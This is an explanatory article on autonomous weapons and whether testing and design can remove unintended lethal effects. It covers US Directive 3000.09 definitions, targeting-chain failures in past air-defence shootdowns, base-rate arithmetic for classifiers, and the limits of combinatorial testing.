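# Autonomous weapons: can testing and design remove unintended lethal effects?

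## Autonomous weapons and unintended lethal effects

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human approval once a person has activated it. A typical one combines sensors, a computer that interprets their data, and a warhead or gun. Armed forces want such weapons partly because they could keep operating where jamming cuts the radio link to a human operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

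The lack of human approval creates a safety problem. A person who has to confirm each attack has at least a chance of noticing that the weapon has targeted a school bus. Without that check, most of the protection against a wrong attack has to exist before launch, in the weapon's design, the evidence from its tests, and the choice of where and when to use it. A battlefield can present far more situations than anyone could test, so it is an open question how much test evidence can establish.

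### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the public debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy document usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, where "selecting" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

Under the directive, an *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The idea predates the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under this definition. A more recent candidate is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find,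 choose and attack targets without radio contact, though that description comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence.

An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but it is designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. The standard use is defending a ship or base against a salvo of missiles, which may arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. The American company Anduril has similarly marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning a person who watches and can intervene.

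A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still track the target, rank it among others, time the shot, and steer the final approach. Early versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target with its warhead. An operator flew it and chose the target, and its guidance could then follow that target through the dive even if the radio link dropped.

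A weapon's hardware alone often does not determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone can complete a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision before it attacks, so it was apparently being used as a semi-autonomous weapon. The classification of the Turkish Kargu-2 is disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces without any data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion.

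The term "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class of targets or even one model of tank. Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether a human has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area.

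US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person meets this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. The person can therefore exercise all of this judgment before launch, when they know least about what the weapon will encounter.

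These terms come from United States policy. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, but they have not agreed on a definition. Draft wording was still under discussion in 2025, and Just Security counts the disagreement over definitions among the main reasons the United Nations does not have the binding treaty it wanted by 2026. The American text may also change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dated that order to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. He asked the defence secretary what would offset the risk if a rushed revision shortened testing.

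### The targeting chain and the example munition

The *example munition* is a hypothetical small drone with a camera, a heat sensor and a single warhead. Before launch, an operator enters a search area five kilometres square, a time limit of thirty minutes and a target type, armoured vehicles. Nobody approves anything after launch. The munition is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition because the operator has selected a general class of target, not a particular vehicle or formation.

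Between launch and explosion it goes through a series of steps, the *targeting chain* (soldiers often speak of a "kill chain").

1. **Sensing.** The camera and the heat sensor turn light and heat into arrays of numbers. Smoke, dust, rain or a low sun can spoil them, and the later steps have nothing else to work from.
2. **Detection.** Software separates patches of the image that might be vehicles from the background of road, field and rubble. It can miss a vehicle, and it can also find one where there is only a shed.
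3. **Classification.** A second program compares each patch with what it learned from thousands of labelled pictures and gives it a score, say 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". The score measures resemblance. It is not necessarily the probability that the object is a tank, and it carries no information about whose tank it is or whether the crew is trying to surrender.
4. **Decision.** The munition checks its rules. Is the score above a set threshold, for instance 0.90? Does the object lie inside the search area? Is there time left? If every answer is yes, it attacks.
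5. **Effect.** The munition dives, makes its last corrections and explodes. Blast and fragments hit the vehicle and whatever stands near it.

If the munition instead sent its picture to an operator after step 3 and waited for an answer, the same airframe would be a semi-autonomous weapon.

The chain is part of a longer process in which staff officers decide what to attack and why, and AI is entering that process too. Bloomberg News reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the US armed forces revised their unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas people currently initiate the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the passage seems to describe a plan rather than current practice.

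### Unintended engagements and failures

The directive calls the harm at issue *unintended engagement*, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes collateral damage (harm to people and things near a target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The definition depends on intention, so it excludes some civilian deaths and includes some events in which no civilian dies. If a commander foresees that an attack will kill two civilians, lawfully accepts this and orders the attack, their deaths are not an unintended engagement. If the example munition destroys a friendly tank or an empty tractor, that is an unintended engagement. *Unintended lethal effects* are the deaths that unintended engagements cause.

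The Department of Defense defines *failure* as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon that an enemy fools has therefore failed, even if nothing in it has broken. This seems right, since the weapon can kill unintended people in either case.

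The directive requires designers to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. If the example munition's threshold were set above the highest score its classifier can give, the munition would never attack a wrong target because it would never attack at all. US policy therefore aims to reduce unintended lethal effects, not to remove them entirely. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and there is disagreement about what the figure should be and who should set it.

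### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The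 United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews. Most autonomous weapons must have a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

These duties bind people and states, and the example munition is hard to reconcile with them. Its operator has to judge distinction and proportionality in advance, for an area of twenty-five square kilometres and a period of half an hour, and nobody is watching who could call off the attack. An unintended death is not automatically a breach, because proportionality is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time. But what an attacker can reasonably expect of an autonomous weapon, like the legal review, depends heavily on how well its makers and testers know its behaviour.

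### Verification, validation and three sources of unintended death

Two kinds of checking produce that knowledge. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* is checking that a system which meets its specification does what its users need in real conditions. These are the ordinary engineering meanings, since the directive requires both but doesn't define them. The source of a fatal error determines which of them can catch it.

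In a malfunction, the weapon departs from its own specification. Suppose the specification forbids the example munition from attacking outside its search area, but a programmer has left out a minus sign that matters only south of the equator. On its first mission there, the munition strikes a vehicle in a village well beyond the boundary. Verification can catch this error because there is a written rule to check against, but only if some test or proof covers southern coordinates. Verification is less complete for parts that wear out or break. Testers can confirm that a sensor fails no more often than the specification permits, but the sensor can still fail if the permitted rate is above zero.

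Unintended lethal effects can also occur when every part works as specified. Suppose the munition must attack any armoured vehicle in its area that scores above 0.90, and it destroys an armoured ambulance that drives in and scores 0.96. Verification finds no fault because the munition met its specification, and more verification against the same specification would only raise confidence in the wrong behaviour. Catching this error requires validation, in which testers run a realistic trial that includes ambulances and surrendering crews, and compare what the munition does with what a commander would want. The directive's phrase "as intended or designed" covers this case, because the munition performed as designed but not as intended. Adversaries deliberately exploit the same gap between design and intent when they use decoys.

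An attack can also go as planned and still kill people nobody meant to kill. Suppose a munition hits a real enemy tank beside a house that everyone believes is empty, and the warhead explodes with the force in its specification. The tank's own ammunition then explodes and kills a family inside the house. Verification can compare the warhead's blast and fragments with a written limit. Validation, for instance through live trials against loaded vehicles among buildings, can test whether that limit still describes the harm when the target is full of ammunition. Neither can establish who will be in the house at the time of the attack. The commander has to estimate that before launch, or the weapon has to sense it on arrival.

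Malfunctions are harder to distinguish from bad specifications when a weapon uses a classifier trained on examples. Engineers cannot describe how an armoured vehicle looks from every angle and in every light, so they supply labelled pictures and set a required accuracy, perhaps 98% on a held-out test set. If a munition that passed verification later mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, the error may fall within the permitted 2%, or the test set may have contained no harvesters.

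The Department of Defense tells testers to confirm that a weapon's AI "is robust according to design requirements", but such a result is useful only to the extent that the requirements are sound. The department also wants confidence that weapons will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This goes beyond the specification and is much harder to meet, because trials cover only the situations that someone thought to stage or that arose by chance.

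## How a targeting system comes to hit the wrong target

An error can occur at any step of the targeting chain, and later steps rarely correct it. If the example munition's heat sensor produces a warm patch where there is no vehicle, the classifier still scores the patch, and the software compares that score with the threshold.

The best evidence on such errors comes from air defence, where armed forces have used highly automated weapons since the 1980s and published inquiries into several shootdowns. Unlike the example munition, these weapons defend a ship or a base rather than search an area, and people took part in every shootdown. But the inquiries trace how a radar signal led to a missile launch, and the example munition would go through similar steps with nobody involved.

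### Faults in hardware and sensors

Some accidents involve no choice of target. In October 2007 an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun, killed nine soldiers when it fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. The gun can aim and fire under computer control, and journalists at first suspected its software. After an inquiry, the South African military instead blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin. Accounts differ on whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. The accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, though it is often cited in arguments about them, because it is unclear whether a computer aimed the gun at anyone.

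Sensing and tracking faults are harder to notice because the rest of the chain keeps working. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The Patriot fault led to a missed interception, but a similar drift in the example munition's estimate of its own position could shift its search area onto a village.

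A sensor can also report something that does not exist. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot radars positioned close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* connects one of these "ghost tracks" with a Patriot missile strike that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which seems to make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the US directive. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an earlier shootdown had led commanders to keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, because they wanted a second look before anything fired. When the false missile appeared, the officer directing the batteries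 from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But only standby had been keeping the system from firing automatically, so the first available launcher fired.

Officials put more of the blame on people. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer, who had not aborted the Patriot missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. These accounts don't really conflict, since the operators made their mistake while their equipment was showing a missile.

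### Classification by fixed rules

To recognise missiles, Patriot's computer compared an object's flight path and other features with criteria that engineers had programmed, rather than criteria learned from examples. Such programmed criteria cause wrong attacks if they are so broad that friendly aircraft can meet them.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the aircraft had met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path happened to fit them as the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry board thought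 the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

One criterion was the lack of a reply from the *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which military aircraft carry to answer coded radio signals automatically. The Tornado's system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about friendly aircraft nearby. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

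The British summary describes the battery as "operating autonomously", but this refers to its weak contact with headquarters. A person still launched the missile.

The American investigation concentrated on the failed IFF system. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release. The British board listed seven further factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. The British account seems more useful to a designer, because a missing reply is poor evidence of a hostile missile if friendly aircraft often fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

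### Classification learned from examples

The example munition's learned classifier can give a high score to a kind of object missing from its training pictures. The last stage of a typical classifier converts its raw outputs into scores that add up to one across its training categories. If those categories are armoured vehicle, truck and car, a combine harvester belongs to none of them, but its scores must still add up to one. Because a harvester is large, boxy and hot, it might score 0.93 for armoured vehicle, 0.06 for truck and 0.01 for car.

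Raising the munition's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would prevent an attack on this harvester, but not on another unfamiliar machine that scores 0.97. Engineers can add a category for "anything else", but they then have to supply enough examples of the objects it should cover.

Unfamiliar objects are more common under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it meets in use. A munition trained in a desert may later fly over snow, or over a country with different tractors. War itself also causes distribution shift. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper critical of these weapons, notes that surroundings change as a conflict continues and that armies may change their uniforms.

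Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* cites a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which states that "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield" than in the limited sample engineers use to build and check a system. The article also describes an October 2020 demonstration by a military sensor company. An executive claimed that the company's targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the video showed a tree and a person walking through a car park marked as identical targets.

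This evidence illustrates that software can make one distinction well and fail at another that a person would find easier. None of it measures how far accuracy falls when conditions change, and a product demonstration from 2020 is little guide to current error rates. Popular Science also points out that soldiers can watch for an error that testing has revealed, such as a camera that confuses trees with people. If an infrared sensor reads the heat of several radiators as a group of people, and no test revealed this error, soldiers have no reason to doubt the weapon until after the attack.

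An enemy can deliberately cause targeting errors. Decoys imitate the features that a sensor or classifier relies on, camouflage hides them, and false signals can corrupt a weapon's estimate of its position. Learned classifiers are also vulnerable to tricks that would not fool a person. In one experiment that Popular Science describes, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. A decoy may only waste a warhead, but it may also draw an attack onto people nearby. Past test results are a poorer guide to future performance when an enemy is looking for these weaknesses.

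### Data that arrive late or belong to another object

A targeting system with accurate sensors can still hit the wrong target if people or software attach the sensor data to the wrong object. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate much of the work from tracking to firing, but the captain decided to fire.

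The crew of the USS Vincennes believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the aircraft was an Airbus and was climbing. In an endorsement in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensors had collected accurate data. He added that Aegis, the ship's combat system, was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so people had to identify it.

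The mistaken identity began when Vincennes picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield that Flight 655 had just left. The range setting on the ship's IFF equipment did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. The operator had set it on the airfield, and he attributed the code to the airliner. Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's historical office, adds in his history *The Fog of War* that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it. The room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

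The investigators could not explain why the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending. Cox attributes this to a change of track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then matched it with a track from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and relabelled it 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

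*Machine Failing* treats this reconstruction as possible but unproven, and mentions that the crew may instead have misread the falling distance as a falling altitude. The display had no indicator for climb or descent, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Both explanations fit the finding that the radar data were sound.

It is hard to tell how much the altitude error mattered. The chairman doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings, and it could have attacked from its true altitude of about 13,000 feet. But the captain of Sides had the correct altitude, and he judged from the gradual climb and the absence of F-14 radar emissions that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. His ship was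 not in the gunfight, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the correct altitude could have changed the outcome.

Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F fighters returning to their carrier from a mission over Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one missile destroyed a jet that the ship had mistaken for an incoming missile. Another narrowly missed the second jet, and nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the officer leading the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes while reports of possible friendly fire spread.

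According to Task & Purpose, the Navy's investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Gettysburg case is therefore evidence about human error rather than autonomy, but it weakens the argument that a person who approves each attack will reliably catch a wrong identification.

Information can also go out of date before the attack. The operator of the example munition may check the search area carefully before launch, but a column of refugees can enter it twenty minutes later. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists changes after launch, both in a weapon's surroundings and in the context for using lethal force, among the possible causes of failure. A ceasefire, for example, could make an attack wrong without changing the munition's camera image.

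A 2026 strike that hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab has drawn attention to target information. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says the strike killed an estimated 120 children. Its cause is not established. The Pentagon had announced an investigation, but the article gives no findings and does not attribute the strike to an autonomous weapon, so the case cannot support a conclusion about autonomy. The article also reports that several targeting experts hope for more automation in this area. Software could, for instance, compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

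### Rules that suit a different situation

At the decision step, a weapon can hit the wrong target because its rules permit an attack that its users would not want. The rules may have made sense in the setting they were written for. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nuclear attack would have justified a very high tolerance for error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, where classification mistakes are more likely.

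Early studies in which Hawley took part found the automatic mode too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance for Patriot units was not to use it. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot crews used it against Scuds. The Army had reason to, since a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to control each part of the engagement.

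The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It recommended more oversight and control by operators. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado complied with the rules of engagement, and the British board of inquiry concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

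Stricter rules that made crews wait for more evidence before each launch might have prevented both shootdowns, but they might also have let a real missile through. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces.

A bad rule is more dangerous in an autonomous weapon because the weapon can apply it repeatedly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that a person who has to authorise each engagement can halt a failing weapon, whereas an autonomous one could keep attacking inappropriate targets until it runs out of ammunition. The example munition has only one warhead, but every munition in a batch would carry the same rules and classifier.

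### Rare targets and the base rate

Even an accurate classifier can cause mostly wrong attacks if real targets are rare. Suppose that a batch of example munitions sees 1,000 vehicles over several missions, and that 10 of them are armoured. The classifier recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and misclassifies 1% of other vehicles as armoured. Each munition attacks the first vehicle that its classifier labels as armoured. On average:

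- correct attacks = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- wrong attacks = 990 × 0.01 = 9.9
- share of attacks that are wrong = 9.9 ÷ (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 51%

The 1% false-alarm rate leads to a large share of wrong attacks because it applies to 99 times as many vehicles as the 95% detection rate. The *base rate*, here 1%, is the proportion of real targets among everything the weapon scans. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks on wrong targets is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

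Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This classifier labels 98.96% of the vehicles correctly, which would meet a 98% requirement, but a program that never labelled anything as armoured would be correct for 99% of them.

With the classifier unchanged, the result depends heavily on where commanders use it:

| Armoured vehicles per 1,000 | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
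| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

If half of a test set is armoured vehicles, as in the top row, a developer could truthfully report that only 1% of the test attacks were wrong. A commander who sends the munitions against a large armoured column might see similar results. But if the same munitions search farmland for a few hidden tanks, about half or more of their attacks would be wrong. To make 95% of attacks correct with 10 armoured vehicles per 1,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

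The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose the classifier's scores are reliable on the balanced test set, so that 93% of objects that score 0.93 are armoured, which gives odds of about 13 to 1. If only 1% of vehicles in the search area are armoured, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds for the same score fall to about 13 to 99. The probability that the object is armoured is then about 12%, even if armoured vehicles and other vehicles look exactly as they did in the test. The munition would still attack, because the score is above its threshold of 0.90.

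The calculation assumes a constant false-alarm rate, but that rate is an average over different objects. It could be near zero for cars and 50% for combine harvesters. If about 20 of the 990 other vehicles are harvesters, the average is roughly the 1% in the example. During the harvest there might be 60 of them, which would cause 30 wrong attacks against 9.5 correct ones, so about three quarters of the attacks would be wrong. This distribution shift comes only from a change in the mix of vehicles.

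The Patriot shootdowns show the same effect in a real war. The Defense Science Board noted that with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would mean less than one error per million. But no unit could see every flight, and several units often saw the same one, so the true error rate was probably higher.

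The errors look much worse as a share of engagements. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12, or 25%. The difference seems to come from a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot destroyed the Patriot battery, without casualties. The risk per flight, about one in 20,000, would matter most to a pilot flying near Patriot batteries, while someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch would need the share of engagements that were wrong. A claim that a targeting system has a very low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the rate is per flight or per engagement.

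### What no sensor reads directly

In these calculations, an attack is "correct" if the vehicle is armoured, regardless of who owns it or what its crew is doing. Better cameras would help with some of these distinctions, for example by making a marking on the hull easier to see. But the law also protects people on the basis of facts that no sensor measures directly.

Surrender is a form of communication, so someone has to interpret it in context. Engineers can train a classifier to respond to raised hands or a white cloth in camera images. But a tank crew might surrender by stopping, turning the gun away and climbing out, and a crew might also climb out to repair a track. A soldier who has never seen an autonomous weapon may not know what signal it would recognise, or even that it is overhead.

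Injury poses a similar problem. The law forbids attacks on fighters left defenceless by their wounds, but a heat sensor records only a warm, motionless shape. The person could be unconscious, asleep, or lying in wait with a rifle.

Civilian status often has no visible sign. A farmer and a fighter may wear the same clothes and drive the same model of pickup. They differ in whether they belong to an armed group or in what they are doing in the conflict, and a few seconds of video may show neither. More training data does not necessarily solve this, because someone has to label each picture. A labeller who sees only the picture has to guess the person's status, and a test against such labels measures how often the classifier agrees with the guesses.

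Both people and machines also have to infer intent. The captain of the Vincennes inferred that Flight 655, a civilian airliner, was hostile because it had taken off from a military airfield, was heading towards his ship and did not answer repeated warnings.

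## Why no test programme can cover every situation

Testing could have revealed many of the errors behind these shootdowns if someone had staged the right situation. For the British Tornado, testers would have had to combine an unnoticed IFF failure, a missile-like descent, a missing IFF code and a battery with little contact with headquarters. They could have planned for any one of these circumstances, but circumstances can combine in a very large number of ways.

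### How the number of situations grows

Suppose the testers of the example munition list twelve factors that might affect it: sun height, cloud, rain or snow, smoke, terrain, season, flying height, viewing angle, vehicle type, camouflage, civilian traffic and jamming. They allow each factor only five values, such as sun heights of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. That gives 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. At one simulated run a minute, day and night, the testers would need about 464 years to try them all.

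Faster computing helps, but it cannot keep up as testers add more factors. Ten thousand simulators working in parallel would finish in 17 days. If the testers then added five more factors, the number of combinations would grow 3,125-fold, and the same machines would need about 145 years. Engineers call this growth *state-space explosion*. The *state space* is the set of all combinations of surroundings, inputs, internal memory and mission settings in which a system may have to act.

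Even the full set of runs would leave gaps. It includes no run with the sun at 10 degrees, where glare might be worst. The twelve factors also only summarise the classifier's input, which consists of pixels. A colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms. The calculation also treats each run as a single frozen situation. If the munition's behaviour also depends on the situation a moment earlier, the testers have to try about 60 million billion ordered pairs of situations.

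Testing every situation is also impractical for software outside weapons. Armstrong and Mayo, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, consider it impossible in practice to test even small programs comprehensively.

### Why ordinary sampling does not solve the problem

Testers in most fields take a sample and generalise from it rather than testing every case. A large number of possible situations does not by itself rule this out. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, for example, is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

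In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) concluded that neither exhaustive testing nor statistical sampling would adequately cover the state space of a complex autonomous system. The study came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government.

Sparrow and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first is that testers cannot sample situations the way a pollster samples a population whose makeup is roughly known, because they do not know how often a weapon will meet smoke over snow, or a bus beside a tank. Sparrow and colleagues thought this would be true even without an adversary, and an adversary makes it worse by looking for situations that the testers left out. The second reason is that these systems respond to their inputs in complex and nonlinear ways, so good results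 at two tested points are weak evidence about the points between them. A classifier might give a combine harvester a score of 0.20 from one angle and 0.93 from an angle a few degrees away.

Traditional testing still works for a simple system that compares readings from a few sensors with fixed thresholds, because its state space has few dimensions. Sparrow and colleagues give the examples of anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking. The example munition's image classifier is not this simple, but other parts of the munition seem to be. For instance, the rule that checks whether an object lies inside the search area needs only a position and a boundary, so testers can examine it thoroughly.

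This was an expert judgement from 2018, not a measurement, but later assessments broadly agree with it. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), based on a review of 45 papers and conversations with people in industry, also reports that covering all possible scenarios is infeasible. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a specialist workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved.

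### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for a few factors at a time, rather than for all the factors at once. Twelve factors form 66 pairs. With five values per factor, each pair has 25 combinations, such as low sun with snow or high sun with sand, for a total of 1,650. Each run fixes one value for every factor, so it covers 66 of these combinations. Testers therefore need at least 1,650 ÷ 66 = 25 runs to cover them all.

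The same reasoning gives the minimum for larger combinations:

| Combinations covered | Number of them | Minimum runs | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,650 | 25 | 25 minutes |
| All triples | 27,500 | 125 | 2 hours |
| All sets of four | 309,375 | 625 | 10 hours |
| All sets of six | 14,437,500 | 15,625 | 11 days |
| All twelve factors | 244,140,625 | 244,140,625 | 464 years |

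These are lower limits, and real test sets are often larger. With five values per factor, 25 runs can cover all the pairs for at most six factors, so twelve factors take a few dozen runs.

If two particular values always cause a failure when they occur together, a set of runs that covers all pairs will trigger it at least once. The set can miss a failure that needs three values, because any three factors have 125 combinations of values and 25 runs can include at most 25 of them.

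The method is supported by studies of failures in ordinary software, which found that the failures involved at most four to six interacting factors. Tests that covered every combination of six factors might therefore catch nearly all failures. The Tornado shootdown, which involved about four circumstances, would fit that pattern. But it is unclear whether the limit holds for a learned image classifier, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels together.

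The guarantee also covers only the factors that someone has listed. Song and colleagues note that it is unclear how engineers can define a scenario that includes everything relevant. If nobody lists the harvest as a factor, the tests will not vary the number of harvesters.

Testers can use the same arithmetic to judge tests they have already run. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that any set of tests covers some proportion of the pairs, triples and larger combinations. Ten trial flights of the example munition would cover at most 660 of the 1,650 pairs, or 40%, and at most 8% of the triples. A commander could then avoid the untested pairs. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes using combinatorial methods to help map the conditions a model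 can handle and detect when it is leaving them.

### Designed experiments

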